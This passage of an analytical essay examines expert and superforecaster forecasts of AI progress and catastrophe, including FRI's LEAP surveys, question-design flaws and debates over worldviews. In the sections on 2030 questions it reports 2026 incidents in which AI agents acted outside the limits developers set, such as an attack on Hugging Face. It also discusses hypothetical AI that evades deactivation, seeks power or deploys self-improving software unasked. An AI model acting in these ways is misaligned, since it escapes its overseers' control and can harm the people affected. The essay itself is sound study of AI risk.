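That conclusion rests on a small test. According to a note to the post, the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score means five correct answers, and the median forecast for 2026 means about two. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but not always the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2's result was therefore a smaller advance over the earlier models' combined results than the scores suggest. Even so, it reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

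Something similar happened in the eighth wave while panellists were still answering. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the longest tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase was already more than four-fifths of what the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

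The panel also forecast when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. Even if task length doubled only once a year from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts and look closer to the trend, the reverse of what happened with the tournament's AI benchmarks.

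### The disputed question about three scenarios

In LEAP's first waves, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. FRI initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, and contrasted this with the much bolder predictions of AI company leaders. The 23% figure is the best-known number from those waves, but many people, including FRI at first, misread the question behind it.

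FRI had actually asked respondents to forecast a vote share, the percentage of the panel that would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for events. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows that this forecast can differ from the probability a respondent gives the scenario, even if the respondent is perfectly logical. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected vote share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is the best answer if FRI scores people by the square of their error. If it scored them by the size of the error alone, the best answer would be 20%, which also differs from the respondent's 23% probability of rapid progress.

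Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had answered as if FRI were asking for a probability, and others probably did too. The 23% therefore combines answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

FRI corrected the wording in its paper and its announcement. It defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so researchers need something they can score, and that the panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than any one member's. Ezra Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the paper's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this, but thought the question deserved a direct answer because it was one of the few about AI progress in general. The simplest remedy would be to ask panellists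 first for their own probability and then, separately, for the panel's verdict.

Another critic objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious, since it included robots that can load a dishwasher and AI able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours. Someone who expected less had no lower option. One of the paper's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If people disagree that much about what AI can do today, that disagreement will account for part of the spread in their forecasts.

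### Forecasts of catastrophe since 2023

The scenarios returned in LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, when FRI asked about catastrophes in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. This is the threshold that the 2022 tournament used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI:

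| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the forecast risk by five for the two later dates and by more than twelve for 2030. Panellists on both sides said this was because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity, as the skeptics and the concerned group had in 2023.

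These conditional forecasts can't be combined into a single figure for the risk because the flawed question did not provide the panel's probability for each scenario. They do show that a change in timelines would have only a small effect on the total. If we leave out the moderate scenario for simplicity, someone with the median views who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6%. Doubling that chance to 40% would be a big change of mind about the speed of AI, but it would raise the risk only to 5.2%.

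Forecasts from the tournament and LEAP show no sign that experts have become more worried as AI has advanced faster than they expected. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming anything about the speed of progress. LEAP's experts put it at 10%, even when they assumed rapid progress. The lower figure doesn't establish that worry has fallen, because FRI recruited the two groups differently and LEAP's experts may have been less worried to begin with. Forecasts of catastrophe from the same people before and after the surprises of 2025 and 2026 would show whether their views had changed, but these do not appear to exist yet.

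FRI's summary of the ninth wave gives no separate median for superforecasters' forecast of an AI catastrophe, and neither group gave a forecast for extinction. The latest comparable figures for superforecasters come from the small conditional trees study, in which two of seven raised their estimates within a year.

For smaller disasters, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. If such an event happened, superforecasters and experts both thought it as likely as not to come by 2035. In the eighth wave, superforecasters had also been the most optimistic group about AI's overall effect on the United States, with about 70% expecting it to be positive. They seem to expect AI to cause serious accidents that society will survive, so their low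 forecasts for catastrophe in earlier studies don't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

Other recent estimates are hard to compare with these because they concern different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. These estimates are far higher than LEAP's 0.08% or 1%, but the study's definition of catastrophe was much broader. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), it included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. The financial threshold resembles the one in LEAP's question about smaller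 disasters, to which LEAP's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031. Even so, Noetel's experts look more worried, since 18 risks each passed 10%.

Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording.

Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, is also involved in a project that asks AI systems for forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that these systems put the chance that AI will kill around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The second figure is close to the LEAP experts' forecast for rapid progress, but it may add little independent support, because language models learn from human writing, which includes forecasts like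 these. More promisingly, the project also covers losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Such events may happen often enough to score the forecasts, and the results might then provide some evidence about the larger risks.

Individual researchers still give much higher numbers in public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay co-written by Arvind Narayanan, argues that such figures are intuitions presented as measurements, because no validated method produces them. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. He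 objects to forecasts of existential catastrophe, not to forecasts of benchmarks or investment.

### Six of the 2030 questions in October 2026

The questions from the 2023 study have more than four years to run. The table compares six of them with events up to early October 2026. Its last column is an informal reading, not an official resolution by FRI.

| Event by 2030 | Evidence so far | State |
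|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that leading AI models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild | Much longer software tasks, but no public finding that clearly covers all three abilities | Not met |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | Misbehaving agents and a model held back from release | Disputed |
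| The US government requires developers to test AI systems before deployment | An order restricting access to two models | Not met |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | Growth below 3% in the first two years | Not met |
| The median superforecaster from 2022 puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | No new median | Not met |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | Investment rising | Not met |

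The replication question mattered most in 2023, and METR's best-known results don't resolve it. A model that can complete a three-hour programming task has some of the skills it would need to copy itself to another computer, but it might still fail to pay for that computer or to keep its copies running while people tried to shut them down. The question also requires METR or a similar group to draw the conclusion, so a widely reported incident would not be enough by itself.

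In several 2026 incidents, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. Harford suggests that one incident, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, may help explain why Hubinger's warning attracted so much attention. These incidents bear most directly on the question about disabling a power-seeking AI. Stopping a group of agents might count as an attempt to disable an AI, but it might not if the underlying model stays in use. Someone would also have to decide whether the agents were seeking power or only pursuing a task by forbidden means. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model fits the question less well, because keeping a model from the public neither disables nor destroys it.

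The concerned group, unlike the skeptics, had thought a testing requirement was likely. By October 2026, no general federal rule required developers to test AI systems before deployment. On 12 June, the US government ordered a stop to foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The order shows that the government is willing to intervene, as the concerned group expected, but it restricts who may use the models rather than requiring tests.

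The growth question looks increasingly likely to resolve no. Official figures put US growth at a little under 3% in both 2023 and 2024. If it stays near that rate through 2026, it will have to average more than 5% from 2027 to 2030 for the average over the whole period to reach 4%. The source of the growth matters more than whether it reaches 4%. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025. Much of that was spending on data centres and equipment. Such spending can raise growth before AI does much of the work, so even a yes would leave it unclear whether the growth came from building machines for AI or from the work AI did.

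The question about investment has the firmest answer so far. A fall in corporate investment in AI to a quarter of its 2021 level would have reassured the skeptics, but nothing suggests that one is coming. Private investment, a narrower measure, was $130 billion in 2024 according to the research site Our World in Data, and LEAP's median expert expected it to double by 2030.

The answer to the question about superforecasters depends on what the tournament's participants say in 2030. LEAP's experts put the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% even if AI progresses rapidly, so a median of 5% for extinction would require a large change of opinion.

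Original mathematics by AI is harder to judge because the result depends heavily on the standard. AI systems were contributing new results by 2026, so the answer to a question about whether they could do so at all would be yes. The answer to a stricter question would be disputed, because people disagree about how much credit the AI deserves. LEAP's question is whether AI will solve or "substantially assist" in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The median expert in 2025 gave this a 60% chance by 2040. FRI's 2023 question about scientific review articles required AI to write them alone. A proof that a mathematician and an AI system produced together could meet LEAP's standard but not FRI's.

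### How one event can support both sides

Murphy and colleagues warn that if a question is ambiguous, people with opposite views can each claim to have been right. This could happen with the incidents of 2026. A concerned researcher can point out that AI agents did something in the real world that nobody had asked for, as one would expect from the theory of instrumental convergence. A skeptic can point out that people noticed and intervened, that nobody died, and that developers now have a fault to fix. Both descriptions can be accurate. The two people disagree about which features of the event are evidence about a catastrophe decades later, and resolving a question as yes or no won't settle that disagreement.

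Loose wording also affects the study's measurements. Some of the 24-point difference between the two groups' median forecasts on the METR question may reflect different ideas of what evading deactivation involves, rather than different views of what AI will be able to do. To that extent, a clearer question would have scored lower, and the answer would bring the two sides together by less than the expected 5%.

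Very precise wording can be a problem too, because it can exclude relevant events. LEAP asked forecasters when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert and superforecaster gave this a 50% chance by 2030. The June order came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. FRI's strict criterion prevented a dispute over scoring, but it left the question unresolved even after a government had intervened against two leading AI systems.

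It helps to ask people what they would conclude from a result before it is known, because they then commit to an interpretation without knowing which one will suit their side. METR did this with FRI in a pilot study, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance and what would happen to society under several hypothetical findings about AI's ability to do AI research. METR ran the study because people who accept the same measurements still disagree widely about what they imply.

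## Whether the evidence shows a difference of worldview

The findings from 2023 suggest an argument for the worldview reading:

1. The skeptics and the concerned group understood each other's arguments.
2. Questions resolving by 2030 explained little of their disagreement.
3. If people understand each other and near-term facts don't explain why they disagree, they must differ over something deeper than facts about AI.

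The three premises together imply that the camps differ in worldview. The evidence is fairly good for the first, at least for the 22 participants, and for the second, at least for the 36 questions FRI asked about the years to 2030. The third is much weaker because it overlooks facts about AI that nobody will know by 2030.

FRI makes a more cautious claim. Rosenberg and colleagues consider four hypotheses for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations up to 2030, different expectations for later decades, and different worldviews. They think the last two both contribute. They observe that disagreements about AI "often connected to more fundamental worldview differences", but they did not test this.

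One argument that the disagreement goes beyond facts about AI is that neither group gave much weight to the other's opinions, whereas people who disagreed only about facts should change their minds when they learn a new one. But the discussions gave participants little new evidence, so their failure to change their minds shows little about why they disagreed.

### AI as Normal Technology and AI 2027

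Two rival accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and expects it to change society gradually. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others, describes radical change soon after AI automates AI research. The two sides disagree mainly about the speed of change, not the probability of extinction, so they are only a rough parallel to FRI's groups. But they have discussed the nature of their disagreement at length.

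Narayanan and Kapoor consider the disagreement a clash of worldviews. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions and perhaps values that reinforce one another. They regard both worldviews as coherent and warn that people who mix them risk contradicting themselves.

They also think the two sides have different cruxes. For Alexander, much depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it because they think the main bottlenecks lie outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The two thought this was a mistake. They expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities keep improving fast,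 so the release had almost no value of information for them, in FRI's terms.

The AI 2027 side uses similar language. AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". But it explains that disagreement by forecasting that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself and become capable enough to make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant. This seems more like a difference over a forecast than a difference of worldview.

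The two sides set out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in Asterisk in November 2025. It grew out of a workshop that July, where people from both sides spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Both sides expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and they expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025.

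The two sides even agreed that the arrival of "strong AGI" within a decade would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. The joint text in Asterisk defines strong AGI roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Three of the AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

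The disagreement looks more like one over parameters than either side describes it as being. The two sides agree about the next few years and about what strong AGI would mean, but the dates they expect for it are decades apart. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that someone can coherently accept their economic arguments without accepting their safety arguments, so the claims in their worldview may be less closely connected than their definition implies. Near-term evidence could also change their views. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

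There are two reasons not to dismiss the talk of worldviews. First, the agreement about strong AGI is partly a matter of definition, since a machine that can do everything people can do is hardly a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nobody can build such a system in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from long contact with the real world, so the two sides have different ideas of the system whose arrival they are forecasting. Second, they disagree about the present, including how quickly people are adopting AI. On the parameter reading, this should be the easiest kind of disagreement to settle, and Narayanan and Kapoor call for better measurement.

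### How far a skeptic can expect to move

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that near-term questions explained so little of the disagreement partly because the skeptics' forecasts were so low. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising her forecast to 1%, because the law of total probability requires her current forecast to equal the average of her possible future ones. This limit holds even if her forecast would later fall back, since the same averaging applies if she stops updating the moment she reaches 1%.

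Coherent forecasters can give at most a *p/r* chance to their forecast ever rising from *p* to *r*, so they can give at most a one-in-four chance to it ever quadrupling. Seven such forecasters should therefore expect at most 1.75 quadruplings among them, however long they wait. In the conditional trees study, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their forecasts within a year. The sample is too small to show that they were incoherent, but skeptics' forecasts can evidently rise about as often as the limit allows.

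The limit applies only to what skeptics themselves can expect. Their views may still change a lot, and a concerned researcher who thinks they are wrong can consistently expect that.

It also explains why skeptics should expect to change their forecasts little, but not why the gap should persist, since the concerned group could lower its forecasts to match theirs. FRI gives an example of two forecasters, at 1% and 40%, who agreed about what transformative growth would mean. One question would remove more than 99% of their disagreement, even though the skeptic gave that growth only a 1% chance.

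Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to reduce the disagreement much, since they would already disagree less if such a question existed. This can't be a general rule, because in that same example two people disagree enormously and the answer to one question would resolve nearly all of their disagreement.

The law of total probability hardly restricts the concerned group's forecasts. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% can assign a probability of up to about 76% to an answer that would lower her forecast to 1%, provided that the opposite answer would raise it to 100%. But if METR or a similar group does not find the dangerous abilities by 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall only to 22.8%. Explaining the low scores therefore depends largely on explaining why this result would reassure the concerned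 group so little. One possible reason is that they expect most of the danger to come after 2030.

### A disagreement about one later number

Two people can agree about everything up to 2030 and about what the danger is, yet their forecasts of long-run risk may get no closer when the near-term questions resolve. In an invented example, Nora and Omar both give a 30% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down by 2030. They also agree that the chance of far more capable AI arriving in the 2050s is 80% if that happens and 40% if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance that such an AI would destroy humanity, which Nora puts at 40% and Omar at 0.4%.

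| | Nora | Omar | Disagreement on FRI's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20.8% | 0.208% | 0.433 |
| After a yes | 32% | 0.32% | 0.686 |
| After a no | 16% | 0.16% | 0.329 |

The expected disagreement after the question resolves is 0.3 × 0.686 + 0.7 × 0.329, or 0.436. The value of discrimination (VOD) is therefore about −0.8% of the maximum. The expected gap stays at 20.6 percentage points. A question that changed neither forecast would have a VOD of zero. Because Nora and Omar agree on the probability of every event up to 2030, no question about those years can have a VOD above zero.

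If a long list of near-term questions doesn't bring forecasters closer to agreement, that doesn't by itself imply that they have different worldviews. Nora and Omar may disagree about that one number because they have different views of theory and precedent, or because one of them knows more about how to shut down a data centre.

FRI's groups differed somewhat from this pair. They disagreed strongly about some events before 2030, especially the METR question. They roughly agreed about the chance of powerful AI by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow. If later parameters explain most of the gap, questions about later years should do more to close it. But FRI's one question that extended to 2070, on very fast economic growth, had a clearly negative VOD. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, although it is only one question and some participants overlooked a clause that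 changed its meaning.

### Asking about one event at a time

FRI's 2023 participants considered each event separately. By 2030 they will know nearly all the answers, and several small effects could add up. If ten independent questions each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, together they would remove 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. They would remove less if the answers were correlated. For example, ten questions that provided only as much information as three independent ones would remove about 14%.

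FRI did not have ten questions that good. It had 13 convergent questions resolving by 2030, counting only the longer version of each of the two questions it asked twice. If we treat their published scores as independent and combine them in the same way, they remove about 18% of the disagreement. But the 14 divergent questions will resolve too, and including them makes the disagreement about 10% larger than it was at the start.

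This calculation is crude because the scores come from different pairs of people and the answers are certainly not independent. Still, it suggests that asking about one event at a time doesn't fully explain the low scores. Combinations of events could still have effects that can't be seen from any single question, as the superforecasters in the conditional trees study expected. Nobody has asked skeptics and concerned researchers about the same combinations, so we don't know whether they would converge.

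### Who took part and how stable their answers were

FRI chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, and people with extreme forecasts probably differ from their opponents on many points at once. In the earlier four-step example, settling one step still left the forecasts a factor of 64 apart. Choosing people from opposite ends therefore made it less likely that any single question would explain much of the disagreement, even if they differed only on ordinary parameters.

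The selection also confounded worry with profession, since most of the skeptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned participants were. A superforecaster may distrust long theoretical arguments because of her training, whatever she thinks about AI. Comparing worried and unworried superforecasters, and worried and unworried experts, would show whether the difference in reasoning is related to their forecasts or to their profession.

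The sample was also small. Three of the eleven skeptics named the number of steps needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other side. Even if the eleven had been a random sample of skeptics, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 6% to 61%.

The conditional forecasts behind the VOD scores were unstable too. Escalating deaths caused by AI raised the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk in the ten-minute version of the question but lowered it in the hour-long version. Individual answers also varied widely, with one concerned participant putting the chance of extinction at 90% if the answer was yes and another putting it at 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that such differences cast doubt on any given forecast. They also dropped 13 logically incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total, and note that there is little evidence on whether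 people make accurate conditional forecasts.

Some of the apparent failure to converge could be due to random errors in the forecasts rather than a difference of worldview. On FRI's measure, exaggerating a person's reaction to an event lowers VOD by more than understating it by the same amount raises it. If people's errors are equally likely to go either way, questions will therefore look less convergent on average than they are.

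### Selective trust and opposite readings

The best evidence for a difference of worldview is that each group would learn most from a change of mind among its own kind of expert. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who think the other side's reasoning is flawed today can easily imagine that side changing its mind in 2030 for reasons they would still find unconvincing. This is a disagreement about whose judgement to trust, and better near-term data about AI may not resolve it. However, the distrust could itself have come from a disagreement about AI.

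Divergent questions are weaker evidence of a difference of worldview than they may seem. Nora and Omar's question was slightly divergent even though they agreed about the near future. A question can also move two forecasts further apart because the more worried person thinks good news is more likely than the other person does, as with Riley and Claire. This can happen even if they agree on which way the news should move a forecast.

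If the two camps drew opposite conclusions from the same event, that would be stronger evidence that they hold different worldviews. But on very fast growth by 2070 and on the METR question, people in the same group drew opposite conclusions. If opposite conclusions are a sign of different worldviews, the concerned camp had at least two.

On other questions, everyone in the concerned group agreed. They would all be less worried after seven of the events, including a theoretical solution to alignment, and more worried after two others. In one of those two, an AI writes and deploys, without being asked, software that is better than it is at writing AI software. All but one of the skeptics agreed that this would be a bad sign. The skeptics were more divided overall and more likely to answer that an event would make no difference. So the camps usually differed over whether an event would change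 how worried they were, rather than in which direction.

An answer of "no change" is hard to interpret when the starting forecast is 0.1%. A skeptic who spends ten minutes on a question may leave her forecast alone because she thinks the event is irrelevant, which may reveal something about her worldview. But she may also just be rounding, because she sees no point in working out whether 0.1% should become 0.12%.

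The splits inside each group also make it harder to speak of two worldviews. Rosenberg and colleagues say they seem to have measured many sets of views, not two. For some pairs, near-term questions mattered much more than the medians suggest. Pascal, a concerned participant at 9%, gave self-improving AI of this kind a 75% chance by 2030, while Ash, a skeptic at 0.1%, gave it 10%. Learning the answer would remove about 22% of their disagreement in expectation, as the METR question would for Riley and Flint. FRI has begun to look for clusters of people who would converge on the same questions. Such clusters might reveal several smaller disagreements, and events by 2030 could largely settle some of them.

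### Social and motivational explanations

People may also keep their forecasts for reasons that have little to do with evidence. FRI points to research on motivated reasoning, in which people judge arguments partly by whether they want to believe the conclusion. FRI didn't measure pressures from career or reputation, but someone who has built a career on AI safety may find it hard to accept that the danger is remote, and a superforecaster whose reputation rests on resisting dramatic predictions may find it equally hard to make one.

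Conformity would also produce selective trust. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that it is the main reason, but they leave the question to future work. To investigate, researchers could give both groups the same new argument for lower risk, attributing it at random to a superforecaster, an alignment researcher or nobody. If the source changed people's reactions and the argument itself hardly did, they would be responding to the speaker. The experiment still wouldn't show whether they did so out of loyalty or from an honest judgement about who is usually right.

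These explanations apply equally to both sides, so they can't show which forecast is closer to the truth. But they could explain why the disagreement lasts even if there is no deep difference in how people reason. Two people could share the same standards of evidence but each apply them more strictly to conclusions they dislike.

### What lasting disagreement implies

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if three conditions hold. They must start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence. Each must update by Bayes' rule on what they then learn. Their current probabilities must also be common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen different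 evidence and have not told each other what it was.

The proof considers every situation that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. If one person's forecast would be 25% in all of these situations, then the probability of catastrophe, averaged over the whole set using the shared prior, must be 25%. If the other person's forecast would be 0.1% in all of them, the same average must be 0.1%. It can't be both, so the two people can't both be right about what the evidence implies.

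FRI's participants knew roughly what the other side believed and kept disagreeing for eight weeks, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. They may have had different priors, which is the explanation closest to a difference of worldview. Their forecasts may not have been common knowledge in the full sense, which also requires each side to be sure that the other reasons correctly. Gus clearly doubted that alignment researchers do. Or some participants may have formed their beliefs irrationally, for example through motivated reasoning.

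The theorem doesn't favour one of these over the others. Real people never meet its conditions exactly, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether rational people have to share a prior at all. But the theorem does expose a gap in the late-parameter explanation, which places the disagreement in a later decade without explaining why it survives discussion. If Nora and Omar met Aumann's conditions, they couldn't keep disagreeing about the 2050s any more than about 2030. Nora would take Omar's 0.4% as evidence that he knew something reassuring, and Omar would take Nora's 40% as evidence that she knew something alarming.

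People can have different priors without having different worldviews. Two people might start with different expectations about a narrow technical question, such as how often a trained system acquires goals its developers didn't intend, or they might differ about how reliable theoretical arguments are in general. Both count as differences in priors in Aumann's theorem.

### Writing a worldview as a number

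That last difference could be a parameter. Suppose theoretical arguments point to a 50% chance of catastrophe, historical precedents point to 0.05%, and each person's forecast is a weighted average of the two. A concerned researcher who gives theory half the weight would forecast about 25%, while a skeptic who gives it a thousandth of the weight would forecast about 0.1%. They accept the same two estimates and differ only in the weight they give theory, which we can call *w*.

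The size of that difference depends heavily on how they combine the estimates. If they average log odds instead, the same forecasts imply that the researcher gives theory a weight of 86% and the skeptic gives it 9%. The skeptic then takes some account of theory, whereas under the first method she almost ignores it, so the two people's views seem much less foreign to each other. Saying that one camp trusts theory more than the other therefore doesn't mean much until we know how people in each camp turn that trust into a forecast.

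If a worldview can be a number, whether the camps' disagreement over a parameter is a difference of worldview depends on how general the parameter is. A belief about how quickly robots will improve affects forecasts about robots and little else, and a few years of evidence can change it. Someone's *w* affects how they read evidence on many subjects, and no single event will reveal the right value, although a long record of successful and failed theoretical predictions might.

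A difference in *w* should therefore show up on subjects other than AI. Rosenberg and colleagues want to know whether it does, and whether trust in theoretical arguments correlates with accuracy. Researchers could collect theoretical predictions from medicine, economics or engineering that will soon prove right or wrong, and ask both groups how likely each is to be right. If the groups differ only about AI, a general attitude to evidence can't explain the gap.

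A different test would still use questions about AI, but would have both groups assume a series of much later events. For instance, they could assume that AI surpasses people at all physical and cognitive work by 2070, and then that it pursues goals nobody intended. If later parameters explain the disagreement, the forecasts should converge well before the series reaches the catastrophe. If they stay far apart until the last step, the groups must either disagree about that step or have different views of how the events are connected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters assumed only the first event in such a series, AGI by 2070, and their median forecast remained well below the experts'.

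Any such test would have to distinguish trust in theory from a habit of giving high forecasts. That habit may explain why the tournament's participants feared either many kinds of disaster or few. It would help to show forecasters theoretical arguments that some event is practically impossible. Those who trust theory should lower their forecasts, while those who merely tend to give high ones would have no particular reason to.
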